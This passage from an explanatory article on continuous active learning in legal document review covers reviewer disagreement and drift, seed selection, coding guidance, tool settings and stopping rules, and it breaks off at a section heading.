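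The 90 percent figure probably overstates the role of error. Grossman and Cormack decided for themselves which answers were clear, and they sampled only successful appeals, which are likely to include more obvious mistakes than ordinary disagreements do. By 2020 they had changed their emphasis, writing that equally knowledgeable and well-intentioned experts disagree because relevance is subjective. Better instructions may not remove this disagreement. Webber, Toth and Desamito's *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (2012) found that detailed guidelines did not significantly increase agreement, though the study tested only two assessors.

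### One archivist, three readings

Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, eliminated differences between reviewers by studying one expert. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration. He first picked out emails about the Virginia Tech shooting, which were under a legal hold (a duty to preserve documents for a legal matter). He then separated the remaining archival records from non-records, and finally decided which records to restrict.

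At least two years later, Christman judged 2,798 of the emails again without seeing the earlier codes. The overlap between the two readings, meaning the share of emails Christman selected in either reading that were selected in both, was 81 percent for the legal hold, 60 percent for archival records and 64 percent for restricted records.

After another two months, Christman reread the 901 documents on which the first two readings differed, again without seeing the earlier codes. The new codes matched the first reading for some documents and the second for others, and tended to be negative. Christman called it "a challenging review". Cormack and Grossman took this to mean that many of the 901 differences arose because the documents were hard to classify, rather than from simple slips. That interpretation fits their later view of relevance better than their 2012 one.

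A CAL simulation trained on Christman's first reading overlapped with Christman's second reading by 0.80, 0.62 and 0.56 on the three questions. The simulation agreed with the second reading about as well as Christman's own first reading did on the first two questions, but somewhat less well on the third, which concerned restricted records.

### Barristers in the Irish insurance litigation

The archivist worked alone and to a settled professional standard. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, observed reviewers in a setting closer to an ordinary lawsuit, though a very large one. The administrators of a defunct Irish insurance company were suing its former auditors for negligence, claiming about $1 billion. The auditors demanded documents under 74 headings, and the project covered more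 than 300 million unique documents. The administrators wanted to use Grossman and Cormack's own CAL software, so they first tested it against a leading commercial tool, with a budget of about €3 million. The observations about reviewers were a by-product of those tests, which ran from January 2021 to September 2022.

The reviewers were barristers with experience of large document reviews, paid at commercial rates. Seventy of the headings needed a judgement of relevance, too many to keep in mind at once, so the team grouped them into ten broad categories and reviewed one category at a time. The barristers worked in pairs, or in fours of two pairs. Both members of a pair received the same briefing at the same time, and each coded 10 percent of the other's documents so the team could see when their coding began to diverge.

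Paired reviewers agreed on more than 80 percent of their shared documents in eight of twelve reviews, with rates ranging from 56 to 97 percent. The two barristers with the lowest rate agreed on only 56 percent even though they were conferring about what to treat as relevant, and another pair had reached 89 percent in the same category. These are simple agreement rates, so the overlap on responsive documents could be lower.

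In five of the reviews, solicitors independently coded the shared documents as a quality check. They agreed with individual barristers on 69 to 93 percent of the documents, while the barristers in those reviews agreed with each other on 66 to 93 percent. Harbison and colleagues doubt that such a check adds much when reviewers already work in pairs. Agreement rates cannot settle that, because they do not measure whose reading was better, and the solicitors knew the dispute better than the barristers did. But a team that lets a solicitor overrule a barrister is choosing one person's reading over another's, and should not assume it has corrected an error.

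Many disagreements were not about borderline documents. For three categories, the barristers used a four-point scale: "strongly agree", "agree", "unsure" and "not relevant". Partners were at least two steps apart on 13, 11 and 20 percent of the about 2,400 documents they shared in each category. In each category, one partner chose "strongly agree" and the other "not relevant" for between 62 and 113 documents.

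The most striking case was a four-person review of a single category. As a CAL review progresses, the software runs out of responsive documents to offer, so the share that reviewers code responsive should fall for everyone at about the same time. It did not:

| Batch | Reviewer A | Reviewer L | Reviewer D | Reviewer J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 | 92 | 82 | 92 | 100 |
| 31 | 14 | 46 | 69 | 99 |
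| 35 | 3 | 25 | 59 | 100 |
| 39 | – | 3 | 15 | 97 |
| 42 | – | – | 3 | 87 |
| 47 | – | – | – | 86 |
| 50 | – | – | – | 27 |
| 52 | – | – | – | 10 |

*Figures are the percentage of each batch that the reviewer coded relevant. Batches held 200 to 500 documents.*

J continued for 17 batches after A had finished, reviewing at least 3,400 more documents. The other three also disagreed with one another. At batch 31, D was finding relevant documents about five times as often as A.

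Harbison and colleagues several times saw reviewers drift from the correct definition of relevance, even though it was in their briefing notes throughout. This happened with different barristers, categories and software, and more often the longer a review went on. The researchers think reviewers formed their own idea of relevance from documents they had already read, or came to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly. Some had lost track of the definition, while others had a reading that was different but not strictly wrong.

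### What drift does to the ranking

A reviewer who associates certain words with relevance works much as the software does, and the two can reinforce each other. Suppose a barrister in J's position starts coding every email about a routine audit meeting as responsive. The software then moves more emails about audit meetings to the top of the list, and the barrister codes those as responsive too. If colleagues in the same review code similar emails as non-responsive, their decisions counteract the change in the software's weights, but everyone spends time on audit meeting emails that they could have spent on other documents.

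Drift also makes the review look unfinished. The usual sign that a CAL review is nearly over is that few of the top-ranked documents turn out to be responsive. At batch 39, L was coding 3 percent of documents relevant, D 15 percent and J 97 percent. If their batches were the same size, the combined rate was 38 percent, and a manager looking only at that figure would have kept the team going. Without J, the rate would have been 9 percent.

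When a reviewer's definition of relevance narrows, the effect is the opposite. The reviewer rejects documents that belong in the production, the software moves similar ones down the list, and the share of responsive documents falls early. This is easier to overlook because it looks to a manager like an efficient review. In another Irish category, one barrister's relevance rate had dropped to zero by batch 13, while the partner was still coding 33 percent of documents relevant. Harbison and colleagues concluded that the partner had the broader definition, but the rates alone could equally mean that the barrister's had narrowed.

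Harbison and colleagues recorded coding rates but did not rerun the reviews without the drifting reviewers, so nobody knows how much the drift changed the ranking. They did find that this kind of disagreement made the project's recall estimates unreliable.

### Rich and poor batches

Reviewers may also change their standard because of the other documents they see in a batch. Roegiest and Cormack (2016) tested this in a laboratory study, *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, by placing the same documents in different batches. Assessors judged them relevant 54 percent of the time when the surrounding documents came from random or uncertainty sampling, but 42 percent of the time when the surrounding documents were the top-ranked ones, as in CAL. The difference was too large to be explained by chance. An earlier experiment by other researchers also found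 that people were less likely to judge a document relevant when it appeared in a list full of relevant ones.

One explanation is that reviewers judge each document by contrast with the others they see. An email that mentions a contract in passing may look relevant among lunch invitations and irrelevant among drafts of the contract. Cormack and Grossman suggest that reviewers who see many relevant documents may become more discriminating, but these reviewers could also be making more mistakes. Roegiest's *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery* reports no substantial difference in the time assessors took per judgement, so they were not simply hurrying through the richer batches.

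The Irish barristers seemed to do the opposite. Harbison and colleagues had the impression that the rich batches from the CAL software made them more willing to code doubtful documents relevant, while the commercial tool, which mixed in low-ranked documents, made them lose track of the definition of relevance. The laboratory study is better evidence for the direction of the effect because it compared judgements of the same documents. But the barristers worked for months on a real case, where habit may matter more than contrast.

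The direction of drift matters for CAL because the proportion of relevant documents is high in early batches and low in later ones. If the laboratory result applies, reviewers will be strict early on and more generous near the end, which would prolong the review, but if the barristers are typical, reviewers will become stricter over time. Either way, the standard can shift even when the instructions stay the same.

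### The case for "wrong labels in, wrong ranking out"

Many lawyers worry that CAL multiplies reviewers' mistakes. Their argument has five premises:

1. The model learns what is responsive almost entirely from the reviewers' coding.
2. Some of that coding is wrong.
3. A model fitted to wrong codes gives wrong scores to other documents with similar text.
4. Those scores determine what reviewers read next, so early mistakes affect what the model learns later.
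5. Nobody reads the documents left at the bottom, so nobody discovers that their scores are wrong.

A coding mistake that would affect one document in an exhaustive manual review can affect many in continuous active learning. Few dispute that the model depends on reviewers' coding, that some of that coding is wrong, or that the lowest-ranked documents go unread. The disagreement is about how much a wrong code changes other documents' scores and whether later coding reverses the effect.

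Grossman and Cormack reject the idea that one or a few mislabelled documents set off a cascade of errors. They trace this idea to older tools that use the nearest neighbour method, which gives each document the label of the most similar training document. If a reviewer miscodes a training document, every document closest to it gets the wrong label, however many other examples there are. Logistic regression avoids this problem because each word's weight depends on all the coded documents that contain the word. One decision can still reorder the list when there are only three examples, as in the turbine case, but it has little effect when there are a thousand.

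CAL also corrects some mistakes better than others. In the turbine example, later coding soon offset a generous "responsive" code, but documents ranked lower because of a "non-responsive" code could stay unread. The risk is greatest with an unusual document, because if it is the only one of its kind that anyone has read, one wrong code could leave the rest unread.

The claim about "one or a few" documents does not apply to a reviewer like J, who coded at least 5,000 documents in the last 26 batches alone.

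### Training by someone other than the expert

Several experiments have tested what happens when the person training the software reads the request differently from the person whose judgement counts. *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, a short paper from 2013, reports that with a substitute trainer, people had to read on average 25 percent further down the ranking to find as many relevant documents. At that rate, a team that would have read 10,000 documents would have to read 12,500.

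Roegiest, Cormack and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Surrogate Assessments on High-Recall Retrieval*, also found that a single substitute often produced a substantially worse ranking. The ranking still suffered when they swapped the roles and treated the substitute as the authority. If the substitutes had simply been less skilled, the swap should have removed the problem. More likely, the two people had different ideas of relevance, and the software learned the wrong one for the purpose.

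Two changes repaired most, and sometimes all, of the damage: training on the coding of several substitute reviewers instead of one, and having a substitute code borderline documents as relevant. Both give the model a broader definition of relevance, but they require some extra reading.

This runs against common professional advice. In *Less Is More*, Losey (2013) argues that few people should train the software, because it is hard to keep many reviewers "of one mind", though he accepts that a larger group can also get good results with more difficulty. The two positions are compatible if the few are the right people. A single expert whose judgment is the standard is hard to improve on, but a single contract reviewer may make the same mistakes consistently, and adding reviewers who disagree then improves the training.

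Roegiest and colleagues tested passive learning, but Cormack and Grossman ran a comparable test with CAL in their 2017 study. They pointed out that most earlier simulations assumed that the reviewer never erred, and scored the results against the same judgements used for training. To avoid this, they used 49 topics from an old Text Retrieval Conference collection for which three assessors had judged documents. One assessor's judgements were the standard, and the other two assessors each served in turn as the reviewer.

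| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer reads the whole collection | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| CAL, counting every document shown to the reviewer | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| CAL, counting only documents the reviewer coded relevant | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| CAL, with a second reader for likely mistakes | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The software showed 94 percent of the relevant documents to a reviewer who often disagreed with the standard. The reviewer marked so many of them not relevant that recall fell to 55 percent. Of the 45 points of lost recall, 6 came from the ranking and 39 from the reviewer's coding. On one topic, the two reviewers would have reached 34 and 59 percent recall if they had read every document, but their coding produced almost equally good rankings.

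In the last row, a second assessor judged the high-ranked documents the reviewer had rejected and the low-ranked ones the reviewer had accepted. This took about 750 extra judgements per topic and raised recall by 9 points. On the archivist's emails, the same procedure gave similar recall to the full manual review and better precision, with fewer than half as many judgements.

Cormack and Grossman concluded that their results do not support the saying "garbage in, garbage out", and that weaker feedback hardly affects the ranking. This conclusion is well supported for the conditions they tested, but two features of the test favour it. The simulated reviews continued far down the list, until only 6 percent of what the reviewer had seen was relevant, and at that depth a moderately worse ranking loses little recall. The simulated reviewers also worked from fixed judgements, which could differ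 from the standard but could not drift during a review.

Seven years later, both researchers co-wrote the Irish paper, which repeats the same saying as a warning. The two papers are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the 2017 test had no counterpart to J.

### Slips, different readings and drift

Whether CAL works despite wrong codes depends less on their number than on whether they follow a pattern in the text. In the turbine example, suppose reviewers have now coded 100 documents that contain the word "insurer", and that the case lawyer would call all of them non-responsive. Each code again moves the word's weight up or down by 0.5.

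| How the reviewers coded | Responsive | Non-responsive | Weight of "insurer" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As the case lawyer would | 0 | 100 | −50 |
| With random slips on 10 documents | 10 | 90 | −40 |
| One of four reviewers reads the request too broadly | 25 | 75 | −25 |
| All four read it too broadly | 100 | 0 | +50 |
| All four switch to the broad reading halfway | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Random slips are mistakes a reviewer would correct on a second look, such as a mistaken click or a missed paragraph. They fall on all sorts of documents, so their opposing effects on the model's weights largely cancel out. In the table, they weaken the model's evidence about "insurer" but do not reverse it. This may be why Cormack and Grossman found, in the 2026 opioid data, that a model trained on first-pass coding overlapped slightly more with the expert (0.361) than the first-pass reviewers themselves did (0.322).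 Slips do little harm to CAL's ranking, but a responsive email that a reviewer miscodes stays out of the production unless someone checks it.

The effects of a consistently different reading of the request do not cancel out, because the reviewer makes the same choice each time the same kind of document appears. If one reviewer in four has this reading, the other three reviewers' decisions outweigh that reviewer's, and the ranking suffers only moderately. If the whole team shares it, perhaps because of a misleading briefing, the software learns it and cannot detect the problem. The review will appear to go well because the reviewers will agree with one another and with the ranking, so only someone who reads the request differently will notice.

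When reviewers change their reading of what is relevant over time, the model is trained on contradictory examples. In the last row of the table, the weight of "insurer" is zero, so the word no longer affects the ranking, although the reviewers held a definite view of it in both halves of the review. AutoTAR's published steps do not discard older coding, so the model adapts slowly to a change. CAL still works despite a brief lapse or one drifting reviewer in a large team, but it works poorly when there is a lasting change across the team.

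Sometimes the later interpretation is better because reviewers have learned more about the case. Their new decisions then gradually improve the ranking of the unread documents, but the software does not send reviewers the documents they rejected under the old interpretation.

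## Steering a review while it runs

Lawyers can influence a CAL ranking through the seed, the coding guidance, the choice of reviewers, the documents they add by hand and the codes they change later. Experiments suggest that most reviews need little intervention beyond careful coding. It matters most when the software has too little to learn from, or has learned from codes that no longer fit the request.

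### A version with almost no settings

In 2015 Cormack and Grossman tried to remove every human choice from CAL except the seed and the coding. Lawyers usually know the case but are rarely search experts, and a party searching its own files for an opponent may have little incentive to search well. If the method has no settings to adjust, inexperience or a weak incentive is less likely to harm the search.

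Cormack and Grossman's 2014 version of continuous active learning required someone to write a keyword search to find the first 1,000 documents. The new version, AutoTAR, needs only one seed. It also uses random documents as examples and assumes they are non-responsive, so reviewers don't have to code irrelevant documents first. Batches start at one document and grow, with sizes rounded up, so the first ten contain 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 documents, and the software refits its model ten times in the first 55 decisions. Cormack and Grossman chose this growth rate because it needed about as many rounds of computing as the old fixed batches of 1,000.

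They tested three kinds of seed on the four Enron tasks from the 2014 study:

| Method and seed | Task 201 | Task 202 | Task 203 | Task 207 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier CAL | 3,400 | 9,100 | 4,800 | 9,400 | 26,700 |
| AutoTAR, top search result | 2,400 | 8,300 | 3,800 | 8,200 | 22,700 |
| AutoTAR, text of the request | 2,200 | 8,300 | 4,100 | 8,000 | 22,600 |
| AutoTAR, random responsive document | 2,400 | 8,000 | 4,300 | 8,000 | 22,700 |

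*Figures are documents read to reach 75 percent recall. Earlier CAL does better here than in the 2014 study because the researchers rebuilt it with whole words as features.*

AutoTAR needed about 15 percent less reading than the earlier version, though the advantage disappeared at very high recall. It matched or beat the earlier version at nearly every level of recall on 103 subjects in a collection of 804,401 Reuters news articles. It fell behind for part of the review in one of the four real legal matters, then caught up.

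On a few topics, AutoTAR found almost nothing beyond its seed. In one set of tests, these topics had few relevant documents, but human searchers had found them. Cormack and Grossman argue that such a failure is obvious and that the user should start again with another seed or another method. But the failure is obvious only to someone who expects more documents to exist, because a collection with almost nothing responsive would produce the same result.

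At the 2016 Text Retrieval Conference, an automatic CAL system competed with two human-assisted entries. Grossman and colleagues had expected the best human-assisted entry to win easily. Human-assisted entries found more with less effort than the automatic system on some topics, but neither did so consistently. Skilled searching can therefore help, but a team cannot easily tell beforehand whether it will help in its own case.

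### Choosing the seed

The three kinds of seed in the table performed almost identically. When Cormack and Grossman repeated runs with different seeds and random documents, chance made far more difference than the method of choosing the seed.

In *An Exploration of Total Recall with Multiple Manual Seedings*, Pickens, Gricks and colleagues at Catalyst, a review software company, tested whether it matters who chooses the seed documents. Their entry was the lower-scoring of the two human-assisted entries in 2016. Four reviewers, only one of them a practising search expert, each picked about 25 documents for each of 34 topics in the Florida governor's emails. On every topic, two reviewers wrote a single query without seeing any documents and took the first results. The other two could run several queries and read the results, which took them between 4 and 36 minutes.

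Of the 136 resulting sets of seeds, 132 led to high recall after a similar amount of reading. Three of the four exceptions came from single blind queries. On one typical topic, the best and worst starting points were 68 documents apart at 90 percent recall. Pooling all four reviewers' seeds equalled or beat the best individual set on 21 topics, but on five it did no better than the worst. Pickens and colleagues judged this by eye from the gain curves (plots of recall against documents read), and most of the differences were small.

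Many of the topics were straightforward and the searches were short, so a longer search might help more in a difficult case. For an ordinary request, a lawyer who already has one clearly responsive document gains little by looking for a better one.

### Narrow seeds and missing topics

Many requests cover several subjects, and lawyers worry that a review that starts from a seed document about one subject will miss the others. Overall recall could be high even if this happens. If 900 responsive documents concern a turbine's maintenance and 100 concern its design, a review that finds all the maintenance documents and none of the design documents has 90 percent recall.

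*Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports simulated reviews of topics with several facets, or identifiable categories of relevant information. Cormack and Grossman measured recall overall and for each facet, and CAL efficiently reached high recall on every facet.

A likely reason is that documents seldom keep to one subject. An engineer's email about maintenance may mention a design change, and once a reviewer codes it responsive, design vocabulary gains weight too. As reviewers get through the documents most like the seed, more of those at the top of the list are partial matches from related subjects. The random non-responsive examples may also help, because they change every round and keep the ranking from settling too early. Increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 seemed to make AutoTAR worse, which fits this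 explanation. Cormack and Grossman also thought, however, that the larger set might have unbalanced the model.

The result is more reassuring about the seed than about the reviewers. A simulated reviewer accepts the first design document that appears if it was already judged relevant. A real reviewer whose instructions mention only maintenance may reject it, which moves similar documents down the list. Researchers also cannot measure recall on a facet that nobody has identified. A practical precaution is to list the subjects in the request, check after the first few hundred decisions that reviewers have found something on each, and search by hand for a new seed on any subject where they have not. Cormack and Grossman suggested adding seeds for this purpose in their AutoTAR paper, but did not test the idea.

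### Coding guidance and who applies it

Written guidance tells reviewers what the request covers, and it should also tell them which parts of a document to judge. Relativity's *Best practices for Active Learning review* recommends a "four corners" rule, under which reviewers code a document only on the text inside it. The software does not use the document's date, the person whose files it came from or the attachments that accompanied it. (The 2014 research version did use dates and names, so the right instruction depends on the tool.)

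Lawyers often hand over an email together with its attachments, so a reviewer may break the rule by coding a blank covering email responsive because the attached contract is. In Relativity's example, the email contains only a signature and a privacy notice. Coding it responsive teaches the model that privacy notices indicate relevance, and thousands of other emails have one. The team can avoid this by using one field for whether a document's own text is responsive and another for whether to produce it with its attachments.

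In a small study of written guidelines, Webber and colleagues found that longer instructions may not make reviewers more consistent. Harbison and colleagues report that the Irish barristers were extremely poor at sorting documents into categories, and became slower and less accurate as the number of categories grew. So it is probably better to ask reviewers one question about relevance at a time and leave finer sorting until later.

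Having the case lawyer code the first few hundred documents is useful, mainly because it exposes ambiguities before a large team starts resolving them differently. Whether it also improves the ranking is less certain, because a dissenting reviewer's coding had little effect on the ranking in Cormack and Grossman's 2017 simulations. For the rest of the review, several reviewers are safer than a single contract reviewer.

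### What a commercial tool lets lawyers control

Relativity's *Monitoring a Review Center queue*, a manual page updated in September 2026, describes the controls in a current product. An administrator chooses which documents go into the queue, who reviews them and which coding field trains the model. The administrator can also pause the review, reuse a model from another queue, or turn on Coverage Mode, which serves documents in a different order.

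The software normally refits its model when the number of coded documents has grown by 20 percent, which is 10 more documents when 50 are coded and 2,000 more when 10,000 are coded. It also refits after eight hours if reviewers have been working. In Coverage Mode, Review Center refits after 100 decisions or 5 percent of the queue, whichever comes first. The administrator can start a refit at any time. AutoTAR refits each time the number of coded documents grows by roughly 10 percent, once a review is well under way.

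A lawyer who finds an important document by searching can code it without waiting for it to appear in the queue. The next refit will include that document, but coding outside the queue does not trigger a refit, so someone has to start one manually if the document should affect the ranking soon.

The page describes no way to raise or lower the weight of a particular word. If the ranking is full of irrelevant insurance letters, lawyers correct it by coding some of them non-responsive or removing them from the queue. Relativity can also update the ranking model in a software upgrade, which may shift some ranks slightly without any new coding. Nuix's *Perform predictive coding using Continuous Active Learning (CAL)* describes a similar process in which the software periodically learns from newly reviewed documents and the user decides when to stop.

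Two decisions made before the review can matter more than any of these settings: which tool to use and whether to cull the collection by keyword first. In the Irish tests, the same team identified on average over 30 percent more responsive documents with Grossman and Cormack's software than with the leading commercial tool, which never showed them many of those documents. Grossman and Cormack helped write that comparison. On culling, they calculate that if the ranking and the reviewers each find 85 percent of the responsive documents that reach them, the whole process finds 72 percent, but adding a keyword search with 85 percent recall reduces this to 61 percent.

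### Checks during the review

The easiest check is richness by batch, the share of each batch that reviewers code responsive. Relativity plots it for every 100 documents, for the whole team or for each reviewer. A sudden fall may mean that the software is ranking documents poorly or that the guidance has changed, while a sudden rise often follows new documents or a broader definition of relevance. Figures for each reviewer can reveal someone whose coding has drifted, as happened with one of the Irish barristers, but they don't show whose coding is correct. They are also comparable only if everyone draws from the same part of the ranking at about the same time. Low richness does not prove that few responsive documents remain. On one of Pickens and colleagues' topics, richness around the 400th document was a tenth of its level around the 900th.

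Shared documents show disagreement more directly because two people judge the same text, but they cannot reveal a mistake that both people make. They also take time to accumulate. If a pair shares 20 documents from a batch of 200 and agrees on 18, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. Harbison and colleagues found that a 10 percent overlap exposed drifting reviewers quickly but did not stop them from drifting. Someone still has to look at the disputed documents, settle the definition and recode what the drifting reviewer got wrong.

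Lawyers can also reread documents where the model's ranking conflicts with the reviewer's coding. A chart in Relativity shows how reviewers coded the documents at each rank, so a manager can find high-ranked documents coded non-responsive and low-ranked ones coded responsive. This catches isolated slips, as the second reader in the 2017 simulations did. It works poorly against a consistent misreading, because the model learns the misreading and its rankings then match the reviewer's coding. The comparison works better with a score from before the document was coded, since a model tends to fit the examples it was trained on.

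Lawyers can also test the ranking with documents they already know are important, perhaps from interviews with the client. They hold some of these back from the seed and check where those documents rank. If a key report sits near the bottom, the software may have missed a subject or failed to read the file. If all the known documents rank highly, the result is encouraging but limited evidence, because people tend to know about the documents that are easiest to find.

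Samples of low-ranked documents can turn up a kind nobody thought of, and any responsive document in them becomes a new seed. A small sample will usually miss a rare kind. If 100 of 100,000 unread documents belong to an overlooked group, a random sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing none of them. The case lawyer should read these samples separately from the ordinary batches, since the Irish barristers seemed to lose track of relevance when the commercial tool mixed low-ranked documents into their work. Sampling during the review helps improve the ranking but does not replace a test of the finished result.

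### Files the software reads badly

Some files get no usable score. Review Center gives a document a rank of −2 if its text field is empty and −3 if the text exceeds 30 megabytes. Relativity suggests a separate queue for the empty documents and recommends filtering out the very large ones, which somebody must then review in another way. Ranks of −2 and −3 appear on the chart only when the user zooms out. Under the manual's definition, any uncoded document below a chosen rank is "predicted" negative, which would include files the software could not read.

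A file that gets an ordinary low score because the software read only part of it is harder to notice. Relativity says that Review Center ignores numbers, learns little from documents with only a few words, and cannot read text that exists only in an image. It may therefore rank a spreadsheet of test results only by its column headings, and it can rank a photographed contract only by its typed caption. A message that reads "fine, do it" may be the most damaging in the case, but nothing in its text connects it to the subject. Reviewers may not notice this, because they see the whole page on screen while the software receives only the extracted text, so Relativity's guidance tells them to compare the two.

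The remedies depend on the type of file. Optical character recognition turns images of text into searchable text, though a person should still look at poor scans. Lawyers can find spreadsheets by author, folder or file name and review them separately, and they can read short messages as part of the whole conversation.

A review needs a separate starting point for each language. AutoTAR reduces English words to their stems, and its designers acknowledge that this assumes English documents. Even with suitable processing, coding English emails teaches a word-based model almost nothing about German ones, apart from names and borrowed terms. The team needs a responsive German document as a seed and a reviewer who reads German, and should check richness in that language separately. In *Anatomy of a Gen AI Review*, a discovery provider's article on Relativity's blog, Sexton claims that generative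 AI can review foreign languages without translation and images without character recognition. That could help with these files, but the claim comes from a provider and doesn't measure how many documents the technology finds.

### Documents that arrive late

Collections often grow during a review, for example when a witness names another employee or the client finds an old server. In Review Center, the new documents enter the queue at the next refit, and the existing model ranks them. This works well if the new files use the same vocabulary as the old ones. If a second engineering team called the crack an "indication", its emails may rank below marginally relevant documents from the first team.

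A rise in richness after the addition shows that the model has recognised some of the new material. If richness does not rise, the new files may contain little of interest or may use words the model has not learned. To find out which, lawyers can search the new files by hand and code a small random sample from them. They can then add any responsive document they find as another seed. Harbison and colleagues raise a related doubt about the commercial tool they tested. Its users would soon be able to stop it from mixing in low-ranked documents, and nobody yet knew how that would affect its ability to recognise new kinds of document.

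### When the request changes halfway

Suppose a request asks for documents about why a turbine failed, and the guidance tells reviewers to exclude all insurance correspondence. After they have coded 1,000 documents, the judge rules that the request includes letters explaining the failure to the insurer. The coded documents fall into four groups:

| Documents | Number | Contain "crack" | Contain "insurer" | Code before the ruling |
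|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Engineering reports | 300 | yes | no | responsive |
| Letters explaining the failure to the insurer | 100 | yes | yes | non-responsive |
| Letters about premiums | 100 | no | yes | non-responsive |
| Everything else | 500 | no | no | non-responsive |

As in the earlier turbine example, each responsive document adds 0.5 to the weight of every word it contains, and each non-responsive one subtracts 0.5. An unread document's score is the sum of the weights of its words.

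| What the team does | Weight of "crack" | Weight of "insurer" | Score of an unread letter with both words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Codes the next 50 explanatory letters responsive | 125 | −75 | 50 |
| Recodes the 100 old explanatory letters instead | 200 | 0 | 200 |

If the team only announces the new rule, unread explanatory letters score 0 and unread engineering reports score 100, so reviewers may not see a letter for some time. Recoding an old letter moves each weight by a full point, from −0.5 to +0.5, while coding a new one moves it by only half a point. The 100 old letters are also responsive under the new rule and, regardless of the ranking, will stay out of the production unless somebody recodes them.

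The team does not know which 100 they are, so it should reread all 200 rejected documents that mention the insurer. In a real collection, some explanatory letters might say "underwriters" or name a broker instead of the insurer. After refitting the model, the lawyers should therefore sort the other 500 rejected documents by their new scores, reread those near the top and sample the rest. The 300 engineering reports need no second reading, because the ruling only widened the request. Unread documents need no recoding, but the lawyers have to add any insurance files that they left out of the queue under the old guidance.

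Reviewers who missed the announcement may have kept using the old rule for a day or two. Relativity records who coded each document and when, so the lawyers can find and check those decisions too. They should then refit the model manually, because recoding does not increase the number of coded documents and so may not trigger a refit promptly.

If the judge had narrowed the request instead, the team would have had to reread the documents it had coded responsive on the disputed subject, preferably before handing any over. If a ruling widens the request in one respect and narrows it in another, the team must do both searches.

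## Deciding when to stop

Late in a CAL review, reviewers have to read more and more documents to find each responsive one. Some responsive documents almost certainly remain unread, and the lawyers must decide whether to keep looking. To do so, they have to estimate what share of the responsive documents the party has found, which is a statistical question, and judge whether it has found enough for this case, which is a legal one.

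Rule 26 sets no minimum recall, so a recall percentage alone cannot establish that a review is legally sufficient. Recall of 70 percent may be ample in a dispute over unpaid bills if the missing documents are mostly further copies of the same invoices, while 90 percent may be too little in a fraud case if the finance director's messages are among those missed. But a lawyer who argues that more review would cost more than it is worth still needs some idea of how many relevant documents remain to be found.

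### Why the coded documents give a poor estimate

The team knows how many responsive documents it has found but not how many exist. It cannot estimate the total from the documents it has read, because the software picked those for their likely relevance. Suppose reviewers have read 10,000 of 100,000 documents and coded 3,000 as responsive. If the 10,000 were a random sample, the unread documents would include about 27,000 more responsive ones. The actual number left might be 300 or 2,000, and the team cannot tell from the coding alone.

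The latest batch is a better guide to the unread documents than the review as a whole, but the model still ranked it above all of them. The batch also gives no information about responsive documents whose vocabulary the model has not learned.

### How repeated testing misleads

A random sample avoids this problem, but it overstates recall if the team keeps checking it to decide when to stop. A team that sets aside ten randomly chosen responsive documents and stops once the review has reached eight of them, expecting 80 percent recall, will get about 73 percent on average. If all the responsive documents are lined up in the order the review would find them, the ten sample documents divide the line into eleven gaps of equal average length, so the eighth lies, on average, 8/11 of the way along.

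The shortfall arises because the team stops the first time the sample looks good enough, and at that point the sample often makes the review look more complete than it is. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) reports that this stopping method is widely used.

Repeating a stopping test until it passes makes a false pass more likely, even if each test uses a new sample. Some teams review until responsive documents become scarce, then sample the unread documents and stop if the sample contains no responsive ones. Otherwise, they add the sample to the training data and continue reviewing. Suppose 1 percent of the unread documents are responsive and each sample contains 100 documents. A single test has a 37 percent chance of finding no responsive documents (0.99 to the 100th power). If the review between tests barely changes that 1 percent, the chance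 of passing at least one of five tests is about 90 percent. An opposing party who is told only about the final test cannot account for the earlier failures.

### Rules based on falling yield

The stopping rules that require the least extra work use only the codes reviewers have already assigned. The simplest rule is to stop when a batch's richness, the share of its documents that are responsive, falls below a threshold. If the latest batch has richness x, reviewers must read about 1/x documents to find one more responsive document, which is 10 documents at 10 percent richness and 50 at 2 percent.

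Stopping when richness falls below a threshold connects the decision to proportionality, because the threshold reflects how much another relevant document is worth. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) gives an example in which reading a document costs £5 and finding a relevant one is worth £200. At those figures, reading is worth the cost only while at least one document in 40 is relevant. However, richness determines the cost of finding the next relevant document and does not measure recall. Richness might fall to one in 40 at 60 percent recall in one review and at 95 percent in another.

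The knee method looks for the bend in the gain curve, where a steep early rise flattens out. Cormack and Grossman designed it to reach 70 percent recall. The software draws a straight line from the start of the curve to its current end, and the knee is the point on the curve farthest from that line. It then compares the yield before and after the knee:

ratio = (responsive documents found before the knee / documents read before it) ÷ ((responsive documents found since + 1) / documents read since)

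The team stops once it has read at least 1,000 documents and the ratio reaches a threshold. The threshold is 156 minus the number of responsive documents found, but never less than 6. Suppose the team found 900 responsive documents in the first 2,000 and 70 in the next 1,000. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.071, or 6.3, which is above the threshold of 6, so the team stops.

With only 40 responsive documents found, the threshold would be 116, so the method seldom ends a review when there are few responsive documents to find. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 94 mostly small collections from published scientific reviews, and it signalled a stop in only 34 percent of runs.

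Under another rule, known as "2399", the team stops after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every responsive document found. The number 2,399 comes from the size of a random sample large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95 percent confidence, but that sample size has no bearing on when a CAL review is complete.

All these rules depend on the reviewers' coding, so one reviewer who keeps coding documents "relevant" late in the review, as in the Irish litigation, can delay stopping. They also assume that a fall in yield is permanent, but yield sometimes recovers when the software reaches a new kind of document.

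### Estimates from the model's own scores

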